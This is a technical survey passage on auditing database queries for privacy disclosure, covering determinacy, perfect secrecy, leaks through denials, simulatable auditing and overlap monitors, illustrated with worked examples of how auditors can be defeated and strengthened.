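For other queries, the process never ends, and each addition depends on earlier ones, like the steps of a computation. Gogacz and Marcinkowski designed released queries whose additions rewrite strings of symbols by fixed rules. The secret pattern, a many-legged arrangement of rows that they call a spider, appears in red only if the rewriting reaches a certain goal, and no algorithm can determine, for every set of rules, whether it will.

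The finite case needed its own proof because some sets of queries determine a secret on all finite databases but not on all infinite ones. A search through the rounds of the process will find any determinacy that exists when infinite databases are allowed, and a search through pairs of finite databases will find any counterexample when only finite databases count. If the two versions always agreed, running both searches side by side would decide the problem, but the problem is undecidable.

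According to Marcinkowski's tutorial, *What Makes a Variant of Query Determinacy (Un)Decidable?* (2020), hundreds of papers have been written on this subject since the late 1980s. Small changes to the query language can change whether determinacy is decidable. In *Can One Escape Red Chains?*, Głuch, Marcinkowski and Ostropolski-Nalewaja (2018) proved that it is undecidable for regular path queries, which look for chains that fit a repeating pattern, such as any number of loans followed by a gift. *Determinacy of Real Conjunctive Queries. The Boolean Case* (Kwiecień, Marcinkowski and Ostropolski-Nalewaja, 2021) shows that determinacy is decidable when the database reports how many matches a pattern has.

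| Queries | Is determinacy decidable? |
|---|---|
| General relational queries | No |
| Conjunctive queries combined with "or" | No |
| Conjunctive queries | No |
| Regular path queries on networks | No |
| Conjunctive, with released queries that return one column | Yes |
| Conjunctive, with yes-or-no answers | Yes |
| Conjunctive, with only the number of matches returned | Yes |
| Chains of fixed lengths, as in the loans example | Yes |

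Limiting how the user reasons also makes the check easier. A monotone method never withdraws a conclusion when more rows appear in the answers, so it cannot use the "everyone" argument about loans. Deciding whether a monotone method can recover a conjunctive secret from the answers to conjunctive queries is NP-complete. The test treats the secret pattern as a tiny database, computes the released answers on it, and rebuilds a database from those answers, filling the gaps with invented values. A monotone method exists exactly when the secret still holds in the rebuilt database. If the bank had released chains of two and three loans, the rebuilt database would contain a chain of five, a chain of two followed by a chain of three. With chains of three and four, it contains no chain of five, so the test misses the disclosure.

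Benedikt, Kikot and colleagues (2024), in *Monotone Rewritability and the Analysis of Queries, Views, and Rules*, assume the user also knows rules that the data obey. For some kinds of rule, deciding whether any monotone method can recover the protected value from the answers stays in NP, but deciding whether a conjunctive query can do so becomes undecidable.

Even an algorithm that decided determinacy would give an owner little protection. John Doe's lists do not determine salaries in general, yet they disclosed one. *Balancing expressiveness and inexpressiveness in view design* (2020) points out that non-determinacy guarantees only that the secret stays hidden on at least one database. Recent work has not overcome the undecidability. *Identifiability of Relational Queries in Multi-View Pretraining* (2026) uses known dependencies between columns to certify that a set of tables fixes the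 answer to a query. The certificate is sufficient but not necessary, so an auditor relying on it would raise no false alarms but could miss disclosures.

### Conjunctive queries with their answers

Auditing the answers to conjunctive queries is decidable, because whenever a history does not disclose the secret, a small pair of databases proves it. Suppose two databases are consistent with the history but disagree on the secret, with some row r in the secret answer of the first but not of the second. We can shrink both by keeping only one set of matching rows for each released answer, plus a match for r in the first. Both databases still produce every released answer. Deleting rows cannot create new answers, because conjunctive queries test only for the presence of rows, so r stays out of the second database's secret answer.

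If the queries are fixed, the size of the reduced databases is bounded by a polynomial in the length of the answers, so the problem is in coNP. Such problems become harder when the queries can grow too. Chirkova and Yu describe Zhang and Mendelzon's result that deciding whether one query's answer is always contained in another's, given the answers already released, is Π₂ᵖ-complete even when the definitions of the released queries are fixed.

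The deduction about John Doe also depends on the lists being complete. A user who thinks rows may be missing can't be certain of his salary, because another salesperson could be the one earning $50,000. Chirkova and Yu argue that security checks should assume complete lists, because an attacker would. An auditor who allows for missing rows may overlook a disclosure.

### Perfect secrecy

An owner who wants a guarantee for every database can demand that the answers change nothing about what a user believes. Miklau and Suciu (2006), in *A Formal Analysis of Information Disclosure in Data Exchange*, adapted this standard from Claude Shannon's definition of a perfect cipher. They treat each possible row as present or absent with some probability, independently of the others. A secret query S is secure with respect to released queries V if, for every possible answer s and every possible released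 answer v,

P(S = s) = P(S = s | V = v).

Suppose a hospital's table records patients and their illnesses. There are two possible patients, Ann and Ben, and two possible illnesses, flu and measles, and each of the four possible rows is independently in the table with probability ½. The hospital releases the list of patients and keeps the list of illnesses secret. Before the release, the probability that flu is the only illness on the secret list is 3/16, because 3 of the 16 possible tables contain flu rows and no measles rows. If the released list names only Ben, three tables remain possible, and in one of them flu is the only illness, so the probability rises to 1/3. The released list contains no diagnoses, but it still discloses something about the illnesses because a short list of patients suggests a table with few rows.

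If the hospital instead releases the names of patients with measles and protects the names of patients with flu, the two queries depend on different rows, so the released names do not change the probability of any secret answer.

Miklau and Suciu turn this into a test without probabilities. A row is critical for a query if deleting it from some database changes the answer. The secret is secure under every assignment of probabilities exactly when no row is critical for both the secret query and a released query.

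The proof is short for yes-or-no queries. The probability of a "yes" is a polynomial in the probabilities of the rows. For "does anyone have flu?", with probabilities p for Ann's row and q for Ben's, it is p + q − pq. Secrecy requires the joint probability that both queries return "yes" to equal the product of their separate "yes" probabilities. The joint probability has no squared variables, because each row is either present or absent. If a row is critical for both queries, its probability appears in both factors of the product, so the product contains its square. The two polynomials can therefore be equal for all row probabilities only if the queries share no critical row.

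Under this standard, if each released query is secure separately, then all of them together are secure, even if their recipients pool the answers or collect new ones as the data change, so the auditor needs no query history. But the standard is very restrictive, because two statistics that include the same row are never secure with respect to each other. The college in the first section could not release its $90,000 total without violating perfect secrecy for Dodd's salary.

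The guarantee also assumes that rows are independent. If each patient has exactly one illness, a released list of measles patients shows that those patients do not have flu. Miklau and Suciu extend the definition to some kinds of prior knowledge, but not to arbitrary correlations between rows.

Deciding perfect secrecy for conjunctive queries is Π₂ᵖ-complete. The hard part is finding the critical rows, because a row can match part of a query without ever affecting the answer. For example, consider the query "has anyone who emailed themselves emailed anybody?" A row showing that Ann emailed Ben matches the second half, but it can only contribute to a "yes" if another row shows that Ann emailed herself. That other row is enough for a "yes" on its own, so the row for Ann's email to Ben is never critical.

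Miklau and Suciu suggest a quick check that ignores this complication. It compares each condition in the secret query with each condition in the released ones, and rejects the release if a single row could satisfy both conditions in any pair. The check never misses a violation, and they expect false alarms to be rare. It is exact if no query uses the same table twice, because every row that can match such a query is critical for it. Machanavajjhala and Gehrke (2006) related perfect secrecy to query containment, the question of whether one query's answer always includes another's, and used this to find large classes of conjunctive queries for which checking perfect secrecy is tractable.

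### When coincidences are unlikely

Under perfect secrecy, even a tiny shift in probability is a violation, while under full disclosure only certainty is. An intermediate standard requiring only that no possible answer be ruled out would be too weak, as an example from Miklau and Suciu shows. The released answer reveals that Jane works in shipping and that somebody in shipping has the phone number 1234567. Jane may or may not have that number, so nothing is ruled out, but it is now far more likely that she does.

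Dalvi, in *Query Evaluation on a Database Given by a Random Graph*, builds on work with Miklau and Suciu that measures such shifts. In the model, the entries of a small table come from a very large set of n possible values. Before anything is published, the probability of a specific secret, such as "Ann went to clinic B and has HIV", tends to zero as n grows. After publication, it tends to a limit from 0 to 1, where 0 means no leak and 1 means the secret is practically certain.

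Two published facts can each give a secret a limiting probability of 0 and together give it a limiting probability of 1. Suppose one publication shows that Ann went to clinic B and another shows that somebody at clinic B has HIV. Neither reveals much about Ann's diagnosis. Together they make it practically certain that Ann has HIV, because in a small table with many possible clinics, two different records would hardly ever name the same clinic. Collusion, which is harmless under perfect secrecy, can therefore disclose a secret when the standard tolerates small leaks.

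Publishing more data can also reduce disclosure. Suppose the first publication shows that Ann went to clinic B, that somebody at clinic B has HIV, and that Ann went to clinic E with flu. This is evidence that Ann has HIV. A second publication with the clinics swapped is evidence of the same thing. But together they show that Ann went to both clinics with flu, so the HIV records probably belong to other people, and the limit falls to 0.

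Dalvi worked out how hard it is to compute these limits for conjunctive queries that may name particular values:

| Question about the limit | All queries vary | Secret query fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Is it 0? | Θ₂ᵖ-complete | Θ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is it strictly between 0 and 1? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Θ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is it 1? | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Θ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is it below a given threshold? | P·coNP-complete | P·coNP-complete |
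| Does a further publication raise it? | P·coNP-complete | P·coNP-complete |
| What is its exact value? | #coNP-complete | #coNP-complete |

Θ₂ᵖ contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve by consulting an NP solver a number of times that grows at most as the logarithm of the input's length. #coNP problems involve counting the candidates that pass a coNP test, and P·coNP problems involve deciding whether a random candidate passes with probability above one half. Fixing the secret query makes the second and third questions less difficult, but none of the questions becomes easy. All the questions take polynomial time if queries cannot name particular values or require two values to differ, but such queries can express little of practical interest and cannot, for example, refer to a named patient.

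The conclusion about Ann depends on the assumption that records rarely share a clinic. At a clinic with thousands of patients, the same two facts would reveal little. Dalvi notes that statistics such as "ten records per postcode" require a more general model.

### Batches of SQL queries

A hospital that discovers a leak may want to search its log for the queries that could have caused it. Motwani, Nabar and Thomas (2008), in *Auditing SQL Queries*, study this problem for a batch of answered queries and a forbidden view, a query describing what should have stayed confidential. Their definitions of a suspicious batch are based on the rows and columns that the queries use, rather than on what users could deduce.

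Under a semantic definition, the check runs on the actual data. A row is indispensable to a query if deleting it would change the answer. A batch of queries is suspicious if the queries share an indispensable row with the forbidden view and together read the view's columns. Suppose the forbidden view pairs patients' names with their diagnoses. One query lists the names of patients in room 3, and another lists the diagnoses in room 3. If Ann is in room 3, her row is indispensable to both queries, and together they read name and diagnosis, so the batch is suspicious even though neither query is suspicious alone.

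This kind of check can miss what a user learns from an empty answer. If a user asks for Ann's row in the list of HIV patients and Ann is not there, no row is indispensable to the query, because deleting rows cannot change an empty result. But the user has learned that Ann is not on the list.

A syntactic definition uses only the text of the queries, and a batch is suspicious if some possible database would make it so. The definition catches the query about Ann, because Ann could have been on the list. It also flags some batches that touched no confidential row in the actual data. Motwani and colleagues order their definitions by how much they detect and how hard they are to check. One of them, weak syntactic suspiciousness, requires less overlap with the forbidden view, and they found an efficient auditor for it that covers a large class of conjunctive queries. With suitable forbidden views,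 the auditor detects disclosures that link people to their private attributes, and it can screen queries as they arrive.

None of these definitions accounts for rules that connect different rows. *Preventing Inferences through Data Dependencies on Sensitive Data* (Pappachan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a university where all faculty members earn the same hourly rate. Bobby hides his rate, but a user who can see Carrie's knows Bobby's too. A check for queries that read Bobby's row finds nothing, because the user's query reads Carrie's row.

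One remedy is to hide more of the table. Under a standard called full deniability, the visible data must not rule out any value of a hidden entry. A program finds entries that would break this rule, hides as few of them as it can, and repeats the check for the newly hidden entries. It ran efficiently on two datasets. The method assumes that users do not share answers and cannot tell which blanks protect a secret and which prevent an inference.

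### Probabilistic rules with a fast check

Rules about real people often hold only with some probability. *Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference* (Guarnieri, Marinovic and Basin, 2017) describes a medical database where every patient has a baseline 5% chance of lung cancer. Regular smoking adds 25 percentage points, and each parent with cancer adds 15. Researchers can see who smokes and who is related to whom, but can see diagnoses only for patients who joined their study.

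Suppose Carl smokes and has not joined, but his parents, Alice and Bob, have. Bob smokes and Alice does not. Smoking and the base rate put Carl's risk of cancer at 30%. Adding 15 points times Alice's 5% risk and 15 points times Bob's 30% risk brings it to 35.25%. Carl's risk rises to 49.5% if a researcher learns only that Alice has cancer, to 45.75% if the researcher learns only that Bob does, and to 60% if the researcher learns that both do. If no one may put Carl's risk above 50%, either parent's diagnosis is safe to release, but not both.

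Angerona, a system built by Guarnieri and colleagues, enforces limits of this kind. The owner writes policies such as "this user's belief that Carl has cancer must stay below 50%" and supplies a model of what each user believes at the start. Angerona tracks each user's beliefs through the query history and rejects a query if its answer would break a policy. Its guarantee holds for users whose beliefs match the model. If a researcher knows that Carl worked with asbestos and the model omits this, the researcher's belief could pass the limit without Angerona detecting it.

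Updating the beliefs takes the most computation. Angerona expresses the model in ProbLog, a programming language for rules with probabilities, and computing probabilities in ProbLog is intractable in general. Guarnieri and colleagues therefore identified a restricted class, acyclic programs, for which the time grows polynomially with the amount of data. Roughly, these programs have at most one chain of influence between any two facts, so new evidence can spread through the model once without being counted twice. The example of Alice, Bob and their child Carl meets this condition, but a second child would create a loop because the parents would then be connected through each child. In their experiments, the restricted system scaled to problems of practical interest.

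## Why is it not enough to run the checker before each answer?

An online auditor that runs an offline check before each answer can leak information through its denials. It adds the new query and its true answer to the history, and denies the query if the extended history discloses a protected value. A user who knows this rule can often work out from a denial what the answer would have been.

*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) gives a small example. A user asks for the total of three values and gets 15, then asks for their maximum, and the auditor denies the query. Three numbers that total 15 have a maximum of at least 5. If it were more than 5, the auditor would have answered, because any of the three records could hold the maximum. The user can therefore infer from the denial that the maximum is 5, which means all three values are 5.

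### What denials give away

Kenthapadi's doctoral thesis, *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, says that earlier work had overlooked this problem and that attackers could use some published auditors to learn about a large fraction of the people in a database.

A denial can disclose a protected value even when all the queries are of one kind. *Simulatable Auditing in Micro-Databases* (Deng, 2010) gives an example in which a user knows that the maximum of four values is 10 and then asks for the maximum of the first three. If the answer is below 10, the fourth value must be 10, so the auditor denies the query. Otherwise the answer is 10, which discloses nobody's value, so the auditor gives it. The user can therefore infer from a denial that the fourth value is 10.

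Kenthapadi and colleagues showed that an attacker can learn one eighth of a database from a max auditor in this way, on average. Suppose all the values differ and any record is as likely as another to be the largest in its group. The user splits the n records into groups of four and does the following with each:

1. Ask for the maximum of records 1 to 4. The auditor answers.
2. Ask for the maximum of records 1 to 3. The auditor denies this if record 4 holds the group's maximum, which has probability ¼.
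3. If the auditor answered, ask for the maximum of records 1 and 2. The auditor denies this if record 3 holds the group's maximum, which also has probability ¼.

The user learns one value exactly in half of the n/4 groups, or n/8 values in all. Four is the best group size for this attack because, with groups of m, the user learns (m − 2)/m² of the records, which is 1/9 for groups of three, 1/8 for four and 3/25 for five.

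Yes-or-no data can leak completely even when an auditor checks each answer. Suppose six patients have the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, where 1 means ill, and a user asks how many are ill in each pair of neighbours. If two neighbours have the same value, the count is 0 or 2, which would expose both, so the auditor denies the query. If they differ, the auditor answers 1. The user can therefore tell from either response whether the two values match.

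| Patients | Response | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Denied | Same |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | Different |
| 3 and 4 | Denied | Same |
| 4 and 5 | Denied | Same |
| 5 and 6 | 1 | Different |

The user now knows that patients 1, 2 and 6 share one diagnosis and that patients 3, 4 and 5 share the opposite one. To find out which group is ill, the user asks how many of patients 1, 2 and 4 are ill. The auditor's record contains only the two answered counts, and adding a count of 1 to them does not determine any patient's diagnosis, so the auditor answers. Since patients 1 and 2 have the same diagnosis, the one ill person must be patient 4, and the user now knows all six diagnoses. This works for any number of patients, with one query per patient, as long as the auditor denies at least two of the neighbour queries and answers at least one. The approximate Boolean auditor also leaks information,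 because it answers a question about two patients from the same class only if their values differ. Someone who knows one patient's diagnosis can therefore learn the other's by asking about the pair.

Checking for partial disclosure does not help if the auditor ignores its own denials. Shmatikov gives an example that he credits to Nissim. Suppose three values lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor denies any query whose answer would narrow a value to a range of width 1 or less. A user asks for the total of the first two values, and the auditor denies the query, which means that either both are at most 1 or both are at least 99. The user then asks for the total of the second and third, and gets 50. The second value can't be 99 or more, so the first two are both between 0 and 1, and the third is between 49 and 50.

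Denying some harmless queries at random makes each denial ambiguous, but a user can remove most of the ambiguity by asking variations of the same question. Suppose the auditor denies half of the harmless queries. In Deng's example, a denial then raises the probability that the fourth record holds the 10 from 25% to only 40%. But the user can add records whose values are known to be below 10, for example by asking for the maximum of records 1, 2, 3 and 5. If the fourth record holds the 10, the auditor must deny every variation. If it doesn't, the auditor answers each one with probability ½, and a single answer of 10 shows that the fourth record doesn't hold it. After ten denials in a row, the probability that the fourth record holds the 10 is 99.7%.

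The auditor could avoid this by making the same random choice for all equivalent queries, but no algorithm can always recognise equivalent queries in a general query language. Even if one could, half of the harmless queries would still go unanswered.

### Limits on size and overlap

An auditor that never uses the data cannot leak it through denials. The earliest auditors of this kind, often called monitors, check only which groups a user has asked about.

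The simplest monitor denies queries about groups smaller than some size k, and also about groups larger than n − k, since subtracting such a group from the whole database isolates a small one. It does not work. Deng shows why with a table of eight sales commissions:

| Employee | Quarter | Market | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | Domestic | 800 |
| Alice | 1 | International | 200 |
| Bob | 1 | Domestic | 500 |
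| Mary | 1 | Domestic | 1,200 |
| Mary | 1 | International | 800 |
| Bob | 2 | International | 1,500 |
| Mary | 2 | Domestic | 500 |
| Jim | 2 | Domestic | 1,000 |

With k = 2, the user can't ask for Alice's domestic commission directly. But the user can ask for the total of Mary's and Jim's records, which is 3,500, and the total of everyone else's, which is 3,000, so the whole table adds up to 6,500. The user then repeats both questions with "or Alice's domestic commission" added to the condition. The first total rises to 4,300, and the second stays at 3,000 because it already included that record. Together, the new totals count that record twice and every other record once, so her domestic commission is 7,300 − 6,500 = 800. All four groups contain four or five records. The group used for padding, here Mary's and Jim's records, is a general tracker and works for any record in the table.

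A monitor can do better by also limiting how much any two groups overlap. Suppose every query asks for the total of k records, no two groups share more than r records, and the user already knows l of the values. If l + 1 is less than k, the user needs at least

(2k − (l + 1)) / r

queries to find a new value. Kenthapadi and colleagues credit this limit to Dobkin and colleagues and to Reiss. The 1979 article by Dobkin and colleagues proves a smaller number, 1 + (k − (l + 1))/r, by counting how many queries it takes to cover each unwanted record twice.

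The larger number has a short proof. If a user can work out a value, then some combination of the totals, each multiplied by a positive or negative number, cancels every record except that one and the l known ones. So at most l + 1 records remain. There must be totals with both signs, since otherwise nothing would cancel and at least k records would remain. Pick a total P with a positive multiplier and a total N with a negative one. Let u be the number of records in P that appear in no negative total, and w the number in N that appear in no positive total. Each negative total shares at most r records with P, so there are at least (k − u)/r negative totals. In the same way, there are at least (k − w)/r positive totals. The u records and the w records are all different and all remain, so u + w is at most l + 1. Adding the two counts gives the limit.

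Dobkin and colleagues also give sets of queries that reach it. For groups of three that overlap in at most one record, with nothing known in advance, the limit is five queries. Five are enough:

- x₁ + x₂ + x₃
- x₄ + x₅ + x₆
- x₁ + x₄ + x₇
- x₂ + x₅ + x₇
- x₃ + x₆ + x₇

The sum of the last three totals minus the sum of the first two equals 3x₇. A monitor must therefore stop answering everyone who might share answers after four queries in total, until the data change.

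Larger groups do not help much. Suppose a database holds 10,000 people and each query covers a group of 1,000. If two groups may share only one person, the limit is 1,999 queries, but the monitor can never answer more than ten, because eleven such groups would cover at least 11,000 − 55 = 10,945 different people. If groups may share 100 people, the typical overlap between two random groups of this size, the limit falls to 1,999/100, and the monitor has to stop after 19 answers. Overlap limits also rule out ordinary questions, such as one about men followed by one about people over 40, because these groups usually share many members.

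A database can be safe because it has too few records for the queries a disclosure would need. If each query covers 100 records and any two queries share at most one, even the weaker limit means that a disclosure needs at least 100 queries. The first covers 100 records, the second adds at least 99 new ones, the third at least 98, and so on, for a total of at least 5,050. Dobkin and colleagues conclude that nobody can compromise a database with fewer than 5,050 records under these rules, however many queries the monitor answers.

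### Simulatable auditing

A monitor discards more information than it needs to. The user already knows the past answers, so an auditor can use them without revealing anything new, as long as it doesn't use data the user hasn't seen. This is the idea behind simulatable auditing, which Kenthapadi and colleagues introduced in 2005 and developed in a journal version, *Denials leak information* (2013).

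Let q₁, …, qₜ₋₁ be the past queries, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁ the responses to them (each an exact answer or "denied"), and qₜ the new query. An auditor is simulatable if some procedure, called the simulator, makes the same decision about qₜ without the database or the true answer to qₜ. The simulator may use only q₁, …, qₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁ and facts that everyone knows, such as the general distribution of salaries. If the auditor makes random choices, the simulator must deny with the same probability.

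Such an auditor's denials reveal nothing new about the data. Every dataset consistent with the history leads to the same decision, so a denial rules out none of them. The user could have run the simulator and predicted the denial without asking.

Audit Expert, the elimination method for totals of unbounded numbers, is simulatable because its test uses only the groups queried. For other queries, an auditor is simulatable if it denies qₜ whenever any answer consistent with the history would disclose a value, whether or not that answer is the true one. In the opening example, an auditor that follows this rule denies the maximum of the three values whenever their total is 15, because the maximum might be 5. The user learns nothing from the denial, but also never gets the maximum, even when it is 9 and revealing it would be harmless.

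There are infinitely many possible answers to a maximum query, but an auditor needs to test only a few. Suppose l earlier queries share a record with the new one, and sort their answers from lowest to highest. The auditor then proceeds as follows:

1. List the candidates: the l earlier answers, a number halfway between each neighbouring pair, a number below the lowest and a number above the highest. There are 2l + 1 of them.
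2. Add each candidate to the history in turn as if it were the answer to the new query.
3. Skip the candidate if it is impossible, which means that some query in the history no longer has any record that could reach its maximum.
4. Otherwise run the extreme-element test, which finds a disclosure when only one record could reach some query's maximum. If it finds one, deny the new query.
5. If no candidate leads to a disclosure, give the true answer.

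The extreme-element test compares the new answer only with the l earlier answers to queries that share a record with the new query, and its result depends only on whether the new answer is below, equal to or above each of them. These l answers divide the number line into l points and l + 1 gaps. Every answer within a gap gives the same result, so it is enough to test one candidate answer for each point and each gap. Each test makes a pass over the history, so deciding on the t-th query takes time at most proportional to t times the total size of all the groups.

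An example with five records shows what the auditor gains by using past answers. Suppose the user has asked for max{1,2,3} and max{3,4,5} and now asks for max{1,4}.

If both answers were 9, the candidates are 8, 9 and 10, once repeats are removed. An answer of 10 is impossible, since records 1 and 4 are both at most 9. An answer of 8 or 9 leaves at least two records that could reach each maximum. With 8, these are records 2 and 3 for the first maximum, and records 3 and 5 for the second. The auditor therefore answers the query.

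Suppose the earlier answers were 4 and 9. The auditor then has to consider 3, 4, 6½, 9 and 10 as possible answers to the new query. If the answer were 3, record 4 would have a value of at most 3. Record 3 has a value of at most 4, so only record 5 could have the value 9 in its group. That answer would disclose record 5's value, so the auditor denies the query at the first candidate.

A monitor receives the same three groups in both cases, so it can't distinguish the cases. It has to deny max{1,4} in both because the answer would disclose a value in one of them.

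The simulatable auditor also blocks the attack on groups of four. After answering a query for the maximum of four records, it denies any query for the maximum of three of them, regardless of which record holds the largest value, so the denial is unnecessary three times out of four.

### Why bounded data need another definition

Considering every possible answer doesn't work when the user knows limits on the values. As with counts of yes-or-no data, some possible answer always exposes every value in the group, such as a total of zero for salaries or 3,000 for thirty exam marks out of 100. The auditor can't rule out such answers without looking at the data, so it has to deny the first total anyone asks for and every later one that isn't already deducible.

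These answers are possible but extremely unlikely. The rule guards against them, yet it allows an answer that narrows a salary to within a dollar. Kenthapadi and colleagues therefore replaced full disclosure with a definition based on probability.

They assume that each value comes independently from a distribution that both the user and the auditor know. Before any query, the user can say how probable it is that a given person's value lies in a given interval. The definition limits how much the answers may change that probability. It has four parameters:

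- α sets which intervals count. An interval matters only if the value had a probability of at least 1/α of lying in it at the start. This leaves out intervals so improbable that even a harmless answer changes their probability by a large factor.
- λ sets how much change is acceptable. The new probability divided by the old one must stay between 1/(1 + λ) and 1 + λ.
- T is the number of queries that the auditor has to handle.
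- δ is the acceptable risk of failure.

The user and the auditor then play a game with T rounds. In each round, the user chooses a query, which may depend on the earlier rounds, and the auditor either answers it exactly or denies it. After each round, the answers so far determine the probability that each person's value lies in each interval that counts. The user wins if any of these probabilities ever leaves the permitted range. An auditor is private for λ, δ, α and T if no strategy wins with probability above δ.

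For example, with α = 10 and λ = 0.5, if there was a 10% chance that Dodd's salary lay in some interval, the answers must leave that chance between 6.7% and 15%.

### An auditor that samples datasets

Under this definition the auditor can afford to ignore very unlikely answers. To decide whether to give a total, the auditor of Kenthapadi and colleagues works in four steps:

1. Draw many random datasets from the known distribution, keeping to those that match all the past answers.
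2. Work out the answer that each of these datasets would give to the new query.
3. For each such answer, add it to the history and estimate the new probability for every record and interval. Mark the answer as unsafe if any of them has changed too much.
4. Deny the query if the share of unsafe answers is above a threshold a little below δ/T. Otherwise give the true answer.

The auditor decides without using the true answer, so it is simulatable. To anyone who knows only the history, the real dataset looks like one more random draw of the same kind. So if less than a fraction δ/T of the draws give an unsafe answer, the real answer is unsafe with probability below δ/T, and the total risk over T rounds is less than δ.

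The hard part is estimating the probabilities. Suppose every value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The possible datasets for n records fill an n-dimensional cube, and each answered total restricts them to a flat slice of the cube. The datasets consistent with all the answers form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. The probability that record i lies between 0.2 and 0.3 is the fraction of the polytope's volume where it does. Computing such volumes exactly is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem. But a long enough random walk inside the polytope produces nearly uniform samples in polynomial time, and the auditor can use those samples to draw datasets and to estimate the volumes.

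Whether the auditor allows a query for a total depends mostly on the size of the group. Suppose the range from 0 to 1 is divided into fifths, and each fifth's probability may move from 20% to anywhere between 10% and 40% (α = 5 and λ = 1). If the user asks for the total of two values and the answer is 0.4, neither value can be above 0.4, so the probability of the top fifth drops to zero. Only totals between about 0.89 and 1.11 are safe, and these come up about 21% of the time, so the auditor denies the query. For a thousand values, the total is typically within about 9 of 500. If it is 509, the probability that any one person's value lies in the top fifth rises from 20% to about 21%.

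The guarantee depends on how accurate the assumed distribution is. If salaries in a department rise and fall together, or if a user knows more about one person than the auditor assumes, the user's beliefs can change more than it calculates.

Nabar, Marthi and colleagues (2006), in *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing*, built online auditors for maxima, and for maxima and minima in one history, under both full and partial disclosure. For partial disclosure, the probabilities come from working out who might hold each answer. Suppose three different values lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and the answers are max{1,2} = 0.8 and min{2,3} = 0.3. There are three ways to assign the answers, and each is as probable as the width of the range left to the remaining record:

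| Who holds 0.8 | Who holds 0.3 | Range left to the other record | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3, from 0.3 to 1 | 35% |
| Record 1 | Record 3 | Record 2, from 0.3 to 0.8 | 25% |
| Record 2 | Record 3 | Record 1, from 0 to 0.8 | 40% |

Record 1 therefore has a 60% chance of being exactly 0.8, compared with 50% given the maximum alone. A long history has too many assignments to list, so the auditor has to use approximate probabilistic inference.

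### How many questions get an answer

Nabar and colleagues also studied how useful an online auditor is, and found that auditing totals leads to few denials when the database is large. Audit Expert's matrix explains this for totals of unbounded numbers. A safe history for n people can include up to n − 1 independent totals, and users who ask about random groups nearly always reach that limit before any combination of totals isolates one person. A database of a million people can therefore answer almost a million random totals before the first denial.

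Once the history holds n − 1 independent totals, the auditor can give only totals that already follow from it. By the theorem of Erdős mentioned earlier, these cover at most 2.5% of the possible groups in a database of a thousand people, and almost none if the earlier groups were random. Only a changed salary makes room for another independent total, because the new figure is a new unknown. One user can reach this limit for everybody by asking a long series of pointless questions, since the auditor has to assume that users share answers. The auditor can't save room for better questions, either, because it has to decide on each query before the later ones arrive.

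Users of real databases rarely ask about random groups. If every question selects people only by department and age band, and each combination of the two contains at least two people, no history of totals can reveal any one person's value, and the auditor never has to refuse a question.

A simulatable auditor denies some queries that it could safely answer. Less strict rules can allow some of these answers. In the opening example, the auditor could announce that it will give the maximum if that value is above 6 and deny the query otherwise. After a denial, the user knows that three values total 15 and that none is above 6, so each lies between 3 and 6, but no value is determined. The auditor then has to treat the denial as part of the history, because "none is above 6" can combine with later answers to reveal a value.

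Lu and colleagues' auditor for mixed histories derives everything that the user could learn from each denial, and uses that information along with the answers when it audits later queries. Working out what a denial reveals requires the auditor to solve a separate set of optimisation problems, in addition to checking the new answer.

The extra computation needed to keep denials from leaking information varies enormously with the kind of query and the definition of disclosure. Totals of unbounded numbers need none. Maxima multiply the work by at most twice the number of past queries. For partial disclosure by totals, with a thousand records, ten intervals, a thousand queries and a 1% risk of failure, the threshold δ/T is one in 100,000. The auditor therefore needs more than 100,000 sampled datasets to detect answers that rare. For each dataset, it has to estimate 10,000 probabilities, one for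 each record and interval, so it makes over a billion estimates before responding to one query. This takes polynomial time but is hardly practical while a user waits.

Deng applied simulatable auditing beyond statistics, to systems that release tables of individual records with some details blurred. Refusing to release a particular version of such a table can also disclose information about a person. But all these forms of auditing assume that the database either answers exactly or refuses to answer. *QuerySnout* (2022), a paper on automated attacks against query systems, notes that research on auditing has covered only systems that answer exactly.

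## How can a database be protected without solving the hard problem?

The hardness results apply to an auditor that accepts any kind of query, refuses only when an answer would disclose something, always finishes in polynomial time and releases exact answers. A database's owner can avoid the hard problem by dropping any one of these four requirements.

### Fewer questions or more refusals

A database owner can choose to answer only the kinds of query that an algorithm can check quickly. For example, a hospital can list its patients by age and answer only queries about how many patients in an age range are ill. It can then check exactly whether its answers disclose a diagnosis, even though the diagnoses are yes or no. But it can't answer a query about how many smokers over 60 are ill, because the smokers are scattered through the list.

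Alternatively, the owner can let users ask any query and refuse to answer whenever a quick check fails to prove that the answer is safe. The approximate Boolean auditor works this way. Li and colleagues also suggest cutting an exact search short. Integer programming software looks for the lowest and highest values a record could have, given the answers. Once it finds two consistent datasets that differ on the record by at least the owner's tolerance, the record is safe and the search can stop. If time runs out first, the auditor refuses, so it may refuse harmless queries but never misses a disclosure.

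An auditor can run several such tests in turn and answer if any one of them proves the query safe. For example, a second test that tried reversing every diagnosis would have allowed the count of patients 2 and 3 that the approximate Boolean auditor needlessly refused. But both tests use the real data, so an online auditor that relies on them, unlike a simulatable auditor, can leak information through its refusals.

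### Deciding disclosure with a solver

An auditor can check a record with a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that meet a list of conditions. The solver looks for a dataset that is consistent with the answered queries but has a different value for that record. If it proves that no such dataset exists, the history discloses the value.

Modern solvers avoid trying every combination by guessing a value, working out what follows from it and, if they reach a contradiction, adding a condition that rules out the cause. With the earlier counts x + y + w = 1, y + z = 1 and x + z = 1, for example, guessing z = 0 forces x = 1 and y = 1, which contradicts the first count. The solver records that z must be 1 and never tries z = 0 again. In a large problem, one such condition can eliminate a huge number of combinations.

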